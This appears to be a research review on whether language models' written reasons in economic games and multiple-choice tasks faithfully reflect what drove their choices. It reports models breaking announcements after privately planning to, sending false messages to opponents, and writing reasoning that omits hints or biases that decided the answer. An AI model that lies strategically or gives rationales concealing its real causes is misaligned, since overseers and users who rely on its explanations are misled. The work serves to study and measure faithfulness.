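The same format would work in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model could write down the continuation probability, the threshold for cooperating against grim trigger, and its decision. If it wrote 0.75 and 0.5, stated that cooperating is better when the first number is higher, and then chose to defect, its decision would contradict its reasoning.

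### The knowing-doing gap

Models sometimes fail to act on their conclusions. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" between models' reasoning and their play. In its clearest example, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B held a three and a ten of different suits, correctly reasoned that the hand was weak and that folding was best, and then raised.

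GPT-4.1 mini read 20 reasoning texts per model and scored each from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the model's action. The averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models scored higher. GPT-4.1 mini was also one of the players, so it judged some of its own texts.

Wang argues that the knowing-doing gap lies in the reasoning that leads to the conclusion, and that models reliably carry out the decisions they state. Qwen's raise is a counterexample. Wang's parsing problem can't explain it, because Dai and colleagues had a model judge whole texts instead of searching for phrases. The difference may come from the size of the models or from the DECISION line. The scores can't separate faulty reasoning from a failure to carry out a stated decision, because they compare the whole text with the action.

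Training can also produce a good consistency score. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of professional-style poker reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good moves. In a simplified form of poker, the model's consistency score rose from 1.68 to 1.86, slightly above o4-mini's. Its score for getting the facts of the game right rose only from 0.86 to 1.06, and the model still lost to all four conventional poker programs.

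A solver, a program that computes near-optimal play, generated the moves in the training examples, and a language model wrote the reasoning. The researchers then removed examples that scored low on measures including consistency. The model therefore learned from reasoning that agreed with the moves but had not produced them. After such training, agreement between a model's reasoning and its move is weaker evidence that the reasoning produced the move.

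### Predicting a partner's move without using the prediction

In a repeated game, a model can have the right information about its partner and still not use it. Akata and colleagues found this in Battle of the Sexes, where two players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives 10 points to GPT-4 and 7 to its partner, and the other reverses these scores.

GPT-4's partner was a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 stuck to its favourite, so they coordinated only half the time. Over ten rounds, this earns GPT-4 50 points, while matching the partner every time would earn it 85.

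Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern by asking it to predict the partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it only observed the same match between two other players. GPT-4 could therefore have truthfully written "my partner alternates" in a rationale and supported it with correct predictions, even though its choices did not depend on that fact.

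Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 began to alternate from round 6 when the prompt required it to make a prediction before choosing. This suggests that GPT-4 used the pattern once the prediction was in the text, but the prompt also asked it to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes, which could have helped too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 acted on information in the prompt about its opponent. When told that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3 after a defection. When told that the opponent would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, which is the most profitable reply.

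### Private plans, announcements and moves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated what a model plans from what it tells others. Groups of five copies of the same model played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each copy wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose its action after seeing all the announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each played every game 20 times.

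The Diner's Dilemma is the simplest of the six games. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders an expensive dish (worth $10 to the diner, priced at $8) or a cheap one (worth $5, priced at $2). Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill, so each diner is better off ordering it whatever the others do. But if everyone orders it, each diner gains only $2 after paying, instead of the $3 they would have gained if everyone had ordered the cheap dish.

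GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in 96.7% of cases, announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, and it had almost always written in its private plan that it would do so. Shi and colleagues conclude that broken announcements are mostly premeditated, with GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma as the exception. But their figures contain more exceptions. Fewer than half of the broken announcements were premeditated in four of the 17 combinations of model and game that had any, including GPT-5.2 in the El Farol Bar game (32%) and Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma (44%).

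To judge stated reasons, it is more useful to know how often the move matched the private plan. Shi and colleagues don't report this directly, but it follows from their figures for the three games with two actions. If both the plan and the move differ from the announcement, they must be the same. Adding these cases to those in which all three agree gives the following rates:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
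|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 61.5% | 68.4% | 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 53.7% | 64.4% | 90.5% |

In the El Farol Bar game, going out is worthwhile only if fewer than half of the players go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, every player loses $5 unless someone volunteers, and if someone does, the players who don't volunteer earn $1 more than those who do. The best choice in both games depends on what the others do, and the models read the others' announcements between planning and acting. A player who planned to volunteer therefore has a good reason to change its move if two others have promised to volunteer.

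A change of mind is therefore not evidence that the plan was insincere. The researchers asked each model to include in its plan how it would react to the announcements, but they compared the move only with the intended action. A fairer test would check whether the change matched the planned reaction.

The near-perfect agreement in the Diner's Dilemma should also be interpreted with care, because the prompt repeated the model's private plan, including its reasons, before the final choice. A model could match its plan by copying it, as it could with Wang's DECISION line.

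### Reasons addressed to another player

A message to another player can change what that player does. Suppose a model defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma to gain extra points. Its partner will probably retaliate if the model gives that reason, but may forgive the defection if the model says it was a mistake. A model that has learned how such games go might therefore say it made a mistake, whatever the real cause.

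In game theory, "cheap talk" means messages that are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. A reason given in such a message is itself a strategic move, so a reader has to consider what the model could gain by giving it. This particular concern doesn't apply to text that the other players never see.

In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's announcements changed while its orders stayed the same. In the first round of every game, all five copies announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the second round, only 6% of the announcements were false. The average payoff stayed at $2, so Claude was still ordering the expensive dish, but now it mostly said so. Someone who saw only the announcements would have thought Claude had become more selfish.

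False announcements aren't always selfish. In the same game, Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one in nearly every round, so its groups earned almost the full $3 each. But in mixed groups, believing other players' announcements was costly. A single Llama that announced first among four copies of Claude earned an average of 2 cents a round, while each Claude earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama, unlike Claude, treating announcements as commitments.

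Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested whether models' messages depend on having an audience to influence. Their preregistered experiments used one-shot games with two options for each player. The model chose an option and then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who chose last. The researchers did not prompt the model to deceive. A human rater who didn't know the condition recorded which option each message claimed as the model's choice.

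The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player whose message the opponent believes can win by lying. The table adds up the results for eight models, each of which played every version 144 times:

| Version of the game | Messages that contradicted the model's choice |
|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 217 of 1,152 (18.8%) |
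| Matching Pennies, other player has already chosen | 50 (4.3%) |
| Matching Pennies, with a reminder that lying is wrong | 108 (9.4%) |
| Stag Hunt (both players do best by cooperating) | 172 (14.9%) |
| All payoffs zero | 64 (5.6%) |

False messages fell by more than three-quarters when they could no longer influence the other player. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 23 to none. This supports the view that the content of a public message depends partly on what it can achieve.

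Taylor and Bergen's results are weaker evidence that the models lie out of self-interest. In the Stag Hunt, a false message is more likely to hurt the sender than help, yet false messages were almost as common there as in Matching Pennies. Some models may be more inclined to misreport their choice whenever the payoffs differ and the other player has yet to act. All eight models are also old now, and Taylor and Bergen studied false claims about actions, not false reasons.

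Private text is better evidence than public text because the model has no opponent to persuade there, but private text can still be unfaithful. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the private plans may not reflect the underlying process, so they call their measure "self-reported" premeditation.

### When a match is weak evidence

GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in every round of the Diner's Dilemma. If it was already bound to do so before it wrote any reasoning, its plan would have matched its move regardless of the reasons in the plan.

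Agreement between a plan and the move that follows it is more informative when a model's moves vary under the same conditions and the plan predicts which one it will make. But a model may settle on a move first and then write a plan to fit it. A reader who has only the finished text and the move can't tell whether the plan or the choice of move came first.

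## Experiments in which the cause of the choice is known

An experimenter who knows what caused a model's move can check whether the model's stated reason mentions that cause. For example, if swapping two lines of the prompt makes the model defect instead of cooperate, the order of those lines is a cause. This is the strongest test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, because the experimenter can compare the explanation with a known cause instead of judging how well it fits the move. Researchers can establish the cause by changing the situation, editing the reasoning that the model writes before its move, or training a cause into the model.

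### Changing one thing at a time

A factor's effect is the change in the probability of a choice when that factor changes and everything else stays the same:

effect = P(cooperate, original prompt) − P(cooperate, same prompt with one factor changed).

The experimenter submits each prompt many times to estimate both probabilities and count how often the model cites the factor. If the model's explanations are faithful, it should often cite factors with large effects and rarely cite factors with none.

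In an invented example, a model cooperates in 80% of runs of one round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and gives a rationale each time. The experimenter makes two changes, one at a time:

| Change to the prompt | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Effect | Explanations that cite the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the opponent's last move | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 90% |
| Swap the order of the two options | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 0% |

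The model nearly always writes that it is responding to its opponent, but its choice hardly depends on the opponent's last move and depends heavily on the order of the options, which it never mentions. Someone who checked the rationales against the log would find nothing wrong, because the opponent did make the move that the model cites.

With 100 runs of each prompt, the margin of error on the first effect is about 11 points, so the true effect could be zero or 10. It would take about 3,200 runs of each prompt to bring the margin down to 2 points. The effect of the order is large enough to be clear with 100 runs.

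A small effect can also mislead. If the opponent defected in each of the last three rounds, flipping only the latest defection may not change the model's choice, because the other two are enough to make it defect. The experimenter would have to flip all three together to see that the model was responding to them. Flipping a move also changes the running totals of points, and if the experimenter doesn't update those, the prompt will be inconsistent.

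### Influences that models leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

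Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put an answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and the models usually chose it, even though they would often have chosen differently without it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. So a long reasoning trace can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

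The result depends on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning trace | 55.4% |
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The traces acknowledged the hint in 87.7% of cases, while the visible answers acknowledged it in 32.8%. This gap is a problem for studies like *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where GPT-4o coded only the short rationale in o1-mini's answer. If o1-mini behaves like these models, its hidden trace may mention influences that its rationale leaves out.

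The 87.7% is much higher than the figures for Claude and DeepSeek, but the models and hints were different, so it is not evidence that reasoning models have become more faithful. A model can also mention a hint in its trace without giving it as a reason, for instance when it checks its finished answer against the hint.

### Comparing many factors with the explanation

A hint test covers only the influence that the experimenter planted. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured how each main concept in a question affected the model's answer and compared these effects with the model's explanation.

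In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 26-year-old, now a man, in 30% of trials. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

For their main experiments, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept removed or changed. They measured a concept's effect with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If p is the probability of an answer to the original question and p′ its probability after the edit, the divergence is the sum of p′ × ln(p′/p) over all the possible answers. For the swapped options in the invented example, this is

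0.45 × ln(0.45/0.80) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.20) = 0.30.

For the opponent's last move it is 0.001.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions:

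| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Matton and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models, but they used too few questions to be confident in this ranking. On the social bias questions, the plausible range for faithfulness is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

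The single cases are more convincing. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of wealth, GPT-4o frequently chose the man who had asked for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently led it to answer "undetermined", but its explanations never cited wealth.

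GPT-3.5 scored fairly high (0.72) on the same question because it always cited the men's tasks. However, it cited wealth in only 2% of its explanations, even though wealth had nearly as large an effect as the tasks. A good overall score can therefore hide a serious omission, so it is safer to look at each factor's effect and citation rate.

### Causes that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the questions. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts and had an AI investigator test 5 to 15 edits on each case. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", since the story stayed a comedy when "I love being accepted" replaced it.

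The researchers then trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own response. The models became much better at this, including on kinds of prompt not in the training data. But they were only about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same transcripts. In a further test, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict each other's behaviour as accurately as their own, so Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence of privileged access.

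Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits, but misled strong readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Training on planted hints can produce misleadingly good results. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to write more faithful reasoning on questions with hints. In a single training run, a monitor that read the reasoning improved its score from 0.47 to 0.82. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same method gained 35 points on hints but only 2 on more general questions. A model that has learned to mention hints from professors may still leave out its preference for the first option.

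### Counterfactual tests in games

Researchers have seldom applied this design to economic games. The closest example is *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which models wrote private notes before each action while the researchers varied the conditions. With more players, the models wrote more about the danger of someone else attacking first. GPT-5, for instance, wrote that "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst". The paper reports that the changes in conditions that shifted the models' behaviour also shifted their stated strategic reasoning in the directions theory would predict.

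This is better evidence than a correlation within one condition, because the researchers made the change themselves. But a change in the prompt can affect the notes and the action separately. The models may also have correctly cited the number of players but left out another influence, such as the order of the options.

A fuller test would include features that shouldn't matter, such as the order and labels of the options and the wording of the game. Cook and colleagues found that the models' offers changed when a dictator game was rewritten as a currency trade.

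### Does an omission make an explanation false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to hint tests on the grounds that a model's computation is spread over so many parts that any account in words must compress it. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint may therefore only be incomplete, in the same way that a fire investigator who blames a faulty wire has not lied by leaving out oxygen.

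Zaman and Srivastava planted hints in questions for three small open models. The usual standard counts an explanation as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the model did not mention it. By that standard, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the written reasoning in these cases with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one setting it changed 60% of the time. The reasoning had therefore influenced some of the answers even though it did not mention the hint. They also report that a hint can change an argument in the reasoning, which in turn changes the answer.

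That fairly corrects anyone who claims such reasoning has no effect on the choice. But reasoning can affect a choice without explaining it well, just as a biased referee's report can lead a journal to reject a paper without mentioning the bias.

Their other argument is that if a model omits a hint only because it has to compress its reasoning, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts when sampled repeatedly. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the small Gemma model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers.

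A model could reach about 90% while rarely mentioning the hint. If it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations, the probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. People usually read one explanation, which would leave out the hint 87% of the time. A model that tended to conceal hints but sometimes mentioned them by mistake would produce the same curve.

Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation need not describe every internal step, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors and to describe correctly how those factors guided the decision. Mayne and colleagues offer a practical way to decide which factors are important. They say a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related situations. An explanation of a house fire can leave out oxygen, because there will be oxygen in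 the next house too. But leaving out the order of the options in the invented example would lead a reader to expect 80% cooperation in a prompt where the real figure is 45%.

Some explanations also overstate the influence of the reasons they give. In one explanation in the nursing example, GPT-3.5 favoured the younger applicant for her problem-solving skills. After the swap, it wrote that the older applicant's age and experience might give her an advantage. Both reasons were available both times, and the model used whichever one favoured the woman. Likewise, if a model cooperates almost as often after a defection, "I cooperated because my opponent did" overstates the influence of the opponent's move.

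### Editing the reasoning

An experimenter can change what the model has written about the game instead of changing the game itself. According to Barez and colleagues, a statement is irrelevant to the model's answer if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer the same.

Lanham and colleagues introduced several tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the model's reasoning off early and asked for the answer, inserted mistakes and let the model continue, or replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had not depended on the reasoning. This dependence varied widely between tasks and was not strongly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The model depended on its reasoning most in two sets of logic problems, possibly because it could not solve them without writing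 out its reasoning.

Later work fits this explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines whether a wrong step limits what the model writes next, and links the reasoning's causal role to the task's difficulty.

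Written reasoning can change a model's choice in a prisoner's dilemma, even though models can play the game with a single letter. Unlike a sum, a move in the game has no correct answer for the model to work out, but writing can bring up considerations that would otherwise have had little weight. In the traces that Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted sentence by sentence, the probability of defecting changed a great deal.

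An inserted error may make no difference even when the model uses its reasoning, because the model can correct the error. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model writes a wrong intermediate result and later continues with the right one, without mentioning the correction. For example, it might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 and then add 13 to the perimeter. In a game, the log remains in the prompt. If the experimenter inserts "the opponent has defected three times" and the log shows one defection, the model may rely on the log instead.

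In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, Gemini miscalculated the expected length of a match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, then cooperated. To test whether the mistake led it to cooperate, an experimenter could replace the 4 with 1.33, delete everything after it, and have Gemini continue from there 100 times. For comparison, Gemini would also continue 100 times from the same point with the 4 left in. If it defected much more often after the correction, the mistake had helped cause the cooperation.

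### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, varied how much language models reasoned in a one-shot public goods game. Each of the four players could contribute all of their 100 points or none, and the experimenters doubled the pot.

GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Requiring five or six steps was enough to produce most of this drop. In a separate test, Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

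These two experiments vary the reasoning within one model. Most of the paper's other results compare models with and without built-in reasoning. In 100 one-shot trials per game, they cooperated this often:

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
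| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Only the Claude row compares a model with itself, and the difference there is just 4 to 6 points. The models in the other pairs also differ in their training, so o1 might cooperate less than GPT-4o either because of what it writes before it answers or because its training made it more selfish regardless of what it writes.

The repeated game has the same limitation. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them in advance that the game would repeat. Groups with only GPT-4o kept cooperating at an extremely high rate, while groups with only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o became less cooperative and o1 more so, and overall cooperation ended below 50%. These results show how the two models affect each other, but not how reasoning affects either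 one.

Li and Shirado's claim that reasoning reduces cooperation is therefore well supported for GPT-4o in a single one-shot game. Even there, it is unclear which part of the reasoning had the effect. In the paper's example of a five-step list, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A control with 15 lines about the rules or the good of the group would show whether the effect came from the content or just from the writing. The request to reflect could also have acted as a hint that the first answer was wrong, and Wu found that models often change their answers after such hints.

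In this experiment, asking GPT-4o to reason made it go from nearly always contributing to mostly keeping its points. A rationale for keeping the points could therefore be faithful to the choice that followed it without explaining why GPT-4o contributes when it isn't asked to reason.

### Training a preference into the model

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created the cause of the choices themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

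The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training data never included the weights. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used these to calculate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These conversations did not include the models' choices, so the models could not infer the weights from them.

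Common sense was no help either, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences. In a second round of training, they gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new decision-makers, for whom the models had to rely on their own ideas of what such a character would want. The correlations were as follows:

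| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original models' reports and weights used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights used, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Own weights, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Own weights, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

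A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights used, and 0.74 means about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people in comparable studies is about 0.80. The models' reports therefore contained information about what drove their choices, but a single report about one attribute could easily be wrong.

The result for the models' own weights is harder to interpret, because anyone might use common sense to guess what a character would look for in a breakfast cereal. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether another model could guess these weights equally well.

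They also say that they did not test whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose large condos for Macbeth may also have made it more likely to say that Macbeth cares about size. The report would then be accurate because the same training produced both the choices and the report, without the model examining how it chooses. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) nevertheless calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. It raises more doubts about experiments in which models predict properties of their own answers, because a model can succeed by working out the answer internally and then reporting the property. That method is less useful here, because a single simulated choice between two condos doesn't reveal the five weights.

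Models can report planted weights but leave out planted hints, and two differences between the experiments may explain this. Plunkett and colleagues asked directly about named attributes, whereas hint tests usually check whether the model mentions the hint unprompted. The weights are also lasting preferences, while a hint affects only one answer. A model might therefore describe its general attitude to fairness quite well and still fail to report that the order of the options decided its last move.

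The method would suit repeated games. Researchers could train a model to give known weights to its own points, its partner's points, the partner's last move and the chance of another round, and then ask it about those weights after a match.

### When a correct report is not introspection

A model can describe itself correctly without examining its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer-based language model because it was trained to say so. The paper therefore requires a report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that the report would change if the internal state it describes changed.

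In concept injection, researchers add the activation pattern for a concept directly to a model's internal activations and ask the model about its state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) stresses that the visible text stays the same, so the model can't get the answer by reading the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models sometimes reported the injected concept accurately, but not consistently. An injected concept is also much simpler to report than the reason for a defection.

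Training can make a model's self-reports more accurate without making them depend more on the internal signal they are supposed to report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that models trained in the ordinary way on examples of self-reports learn a shortcut that bypasses this signal, and that changing the signal during training fixed the problem. A shortcut might also explain the higher correlations that Plunkett and colleagues obtained in their second round. They tested the models on decision-makers who were not in the examples, which rules out memorised reports but not every shortcut.

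*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) follows models through training on new preferences and asks them about those preferences in a separate conversation. The models learned to act on the preferences long before they could report them faithfully. In one example, the model's decisions improved only moderately between two stages of training, to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports rose sharply, to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report. Two versions of a model can therefore play a game almost equally well but differ greatly in how much we should trust what they say about it.

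## Comparing stated reasons with the model's internal states

Suppose a model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma writes, "My opponent is playing tit-for-tat, so I will cooperate." Researchers can check whether the model's activations contain the information that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. They can also alter that information and see whether the move changes. Only the second check tests directly whether the stated reason is faithful, because a model may hold information that it doesn't use. Both checks require access to the model's activations, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small models that anyone can download.

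### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers and represents each token as 5,120 numbers at every layer. The numbers at the last layer determine the probability of each possible next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from these numbers, such as whether the opponent mostly cooperates. Researchers record the activations in many games where they know the right answer. The probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

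score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Training adjusts the weights until high scores go with one answer and low scores with the other. The researchers then test the probe on new games.

The weights also define a direction in which the activations can move. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + λw.

The prompt stays the same. If the direction separates "the opponent mostly cooperates" from "the opponent mostly defects", and the later layers use it, a positive λ should make the model act as if the opponent mostly cooperates.

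### When the model settles on its move

Tirapongprasert and colleagues had the DeepSeek model play 250 thirty-round games, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. The prompt named neither the game nor the opponent's strategy. After each sentence of a trace, the researchers asked the model either for its move (cooperate or defect) or for its opponent's strategy (one of the five), and recorded the probability of each option.

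The researchers say they read the model's final layer because the written trace may not be genuine reasoning. But the software would have drawn the answer from that layer's probabilities anyway, so this method gives more detail about the model's answers without revealing anything beyond what its outputs would show.

The table shows how far through the trace the model's belief about its opponent settled, and how its answers changed between the start and the end of the reasoning:

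| Opponent | Belief settles at (median) | Correct identification, before → after | Probability of the best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Always cooperate | 40% | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Random | 67% | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 82% | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 88% | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

The answer about the move settled much later, at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. If the model had chosen its move first and then written the trace to justify it, this answer should hardly have changed, so the result is evidence against that explanation, at least for this model.

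The 98% figure is less reliable than the changes in the last column. The researchers counted an answer as settled once it stopped deviating from its final value, but they don't say how large a deviation they ignored. Under a strict rule, an answer that drifted from 0.97 to 0.99 near the end would still count as unsettled.

A forced answer also shows only what the model would do if it had to stop at that point. The outcome could still be predictable from the start if nearly every trace leads to the same move. The researchers could have tested this by having the model finish the trace 100 times from each point and counting how often it defected.

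Before any reasoning, the model's probability of defecting was between 0.27 and 0.34 against each of four opponents. After the full trace, it was 0.83 against always cooperate, 0.94 against always defect, 0.87 against random and 0.65 against tit-for-tat. (The figures for grim trigger can't be converted to a probability of defecting, because the best action depends on whether the model has already defected.) Reasoning pushed the model towards defection against all four, although defection is the right choice only against the first three. The smaller rise against tit-for-tat suggests that the opponent made some difference.

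The model recognised tit-for-tat about as well after reasoning as before, but its probability of cooperating fell by half. So a decline in recognition can't explain the fall. The model's belief about its opponent, right or wrong, apparently had little effect on its move until it reasoned. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that it often cooperated when it recognised tit-for-tat and defected when it mistook its opponent for one that always defects.

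That mistake can be reasonable. The prompt shows only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like always defect. The model must have started the defection, but the prompt no longer shows that. "My opponent keeps defecting, so I will defect" would then be an accurate reading of the prompt, and perhaps a faithful reason too.

In one round against an opponent that always cooperates, the model's belief about its opponent settled around the 34th sentence, where the model wrote that the opponent had always cooperated regardless of the model's own choice. The probability of defecting rose sharply within about five more sentences. Across all the games, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. This order is consistent with the model acting on its belief, but an earlier sentence could have changed both, with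 the move changing more slowly.

The researchers also report that in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final answer named the wrong opponent, it had given the right answer earlier. The model would often have picked the right opponent at some point by chance, because it chose from five options after every sentence and its answers sometimes changed sharply. In one round, though, it held the right belief for 17 sentences before abandoning it.

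### Removing sentences

For their second method, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time from a finished trace and used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed in each later sentence. Because neighbouring sentences affect each other more than distant ones, they compared the change for each pair with the average for pairs the same distance apart, and counted a link if the change was at least eight times that average.

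These links connected reviewing the history, forming and checking a hypothesis about the opponent, and calculating payoffs. Against the two most recognisable opponents, the model used about 31% of the trace to identify the strategy. Against the others, the share was about half that, and the model used much more of the trace to review old rounds and revise earlier conclusions.

This is evidence that later parts of the trace depend on earlier parts. It doesn't show how much each sentence affected the move, because the researchers measured changes in the later text and not in the probability of defecting. They also left the later sentences as the model had written them, so the model could still read a deleted point if a later sentence repeated it. In some of the tests on general tasks, by contrast, the model wrote the rest of its reasoning again after an edit.

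### Words that the model doesn't write

The third method looks for ideas missing from the trace. The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

To build the lens, researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over many token positions and, according to *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026), over thousands of prompts. The averages form a matrix J for that layer. If h is the layer's activations at some point in the trace, J × h estimates their effect on the final layer. The model's last step converts this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers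 look at the highest-scoring tokens.

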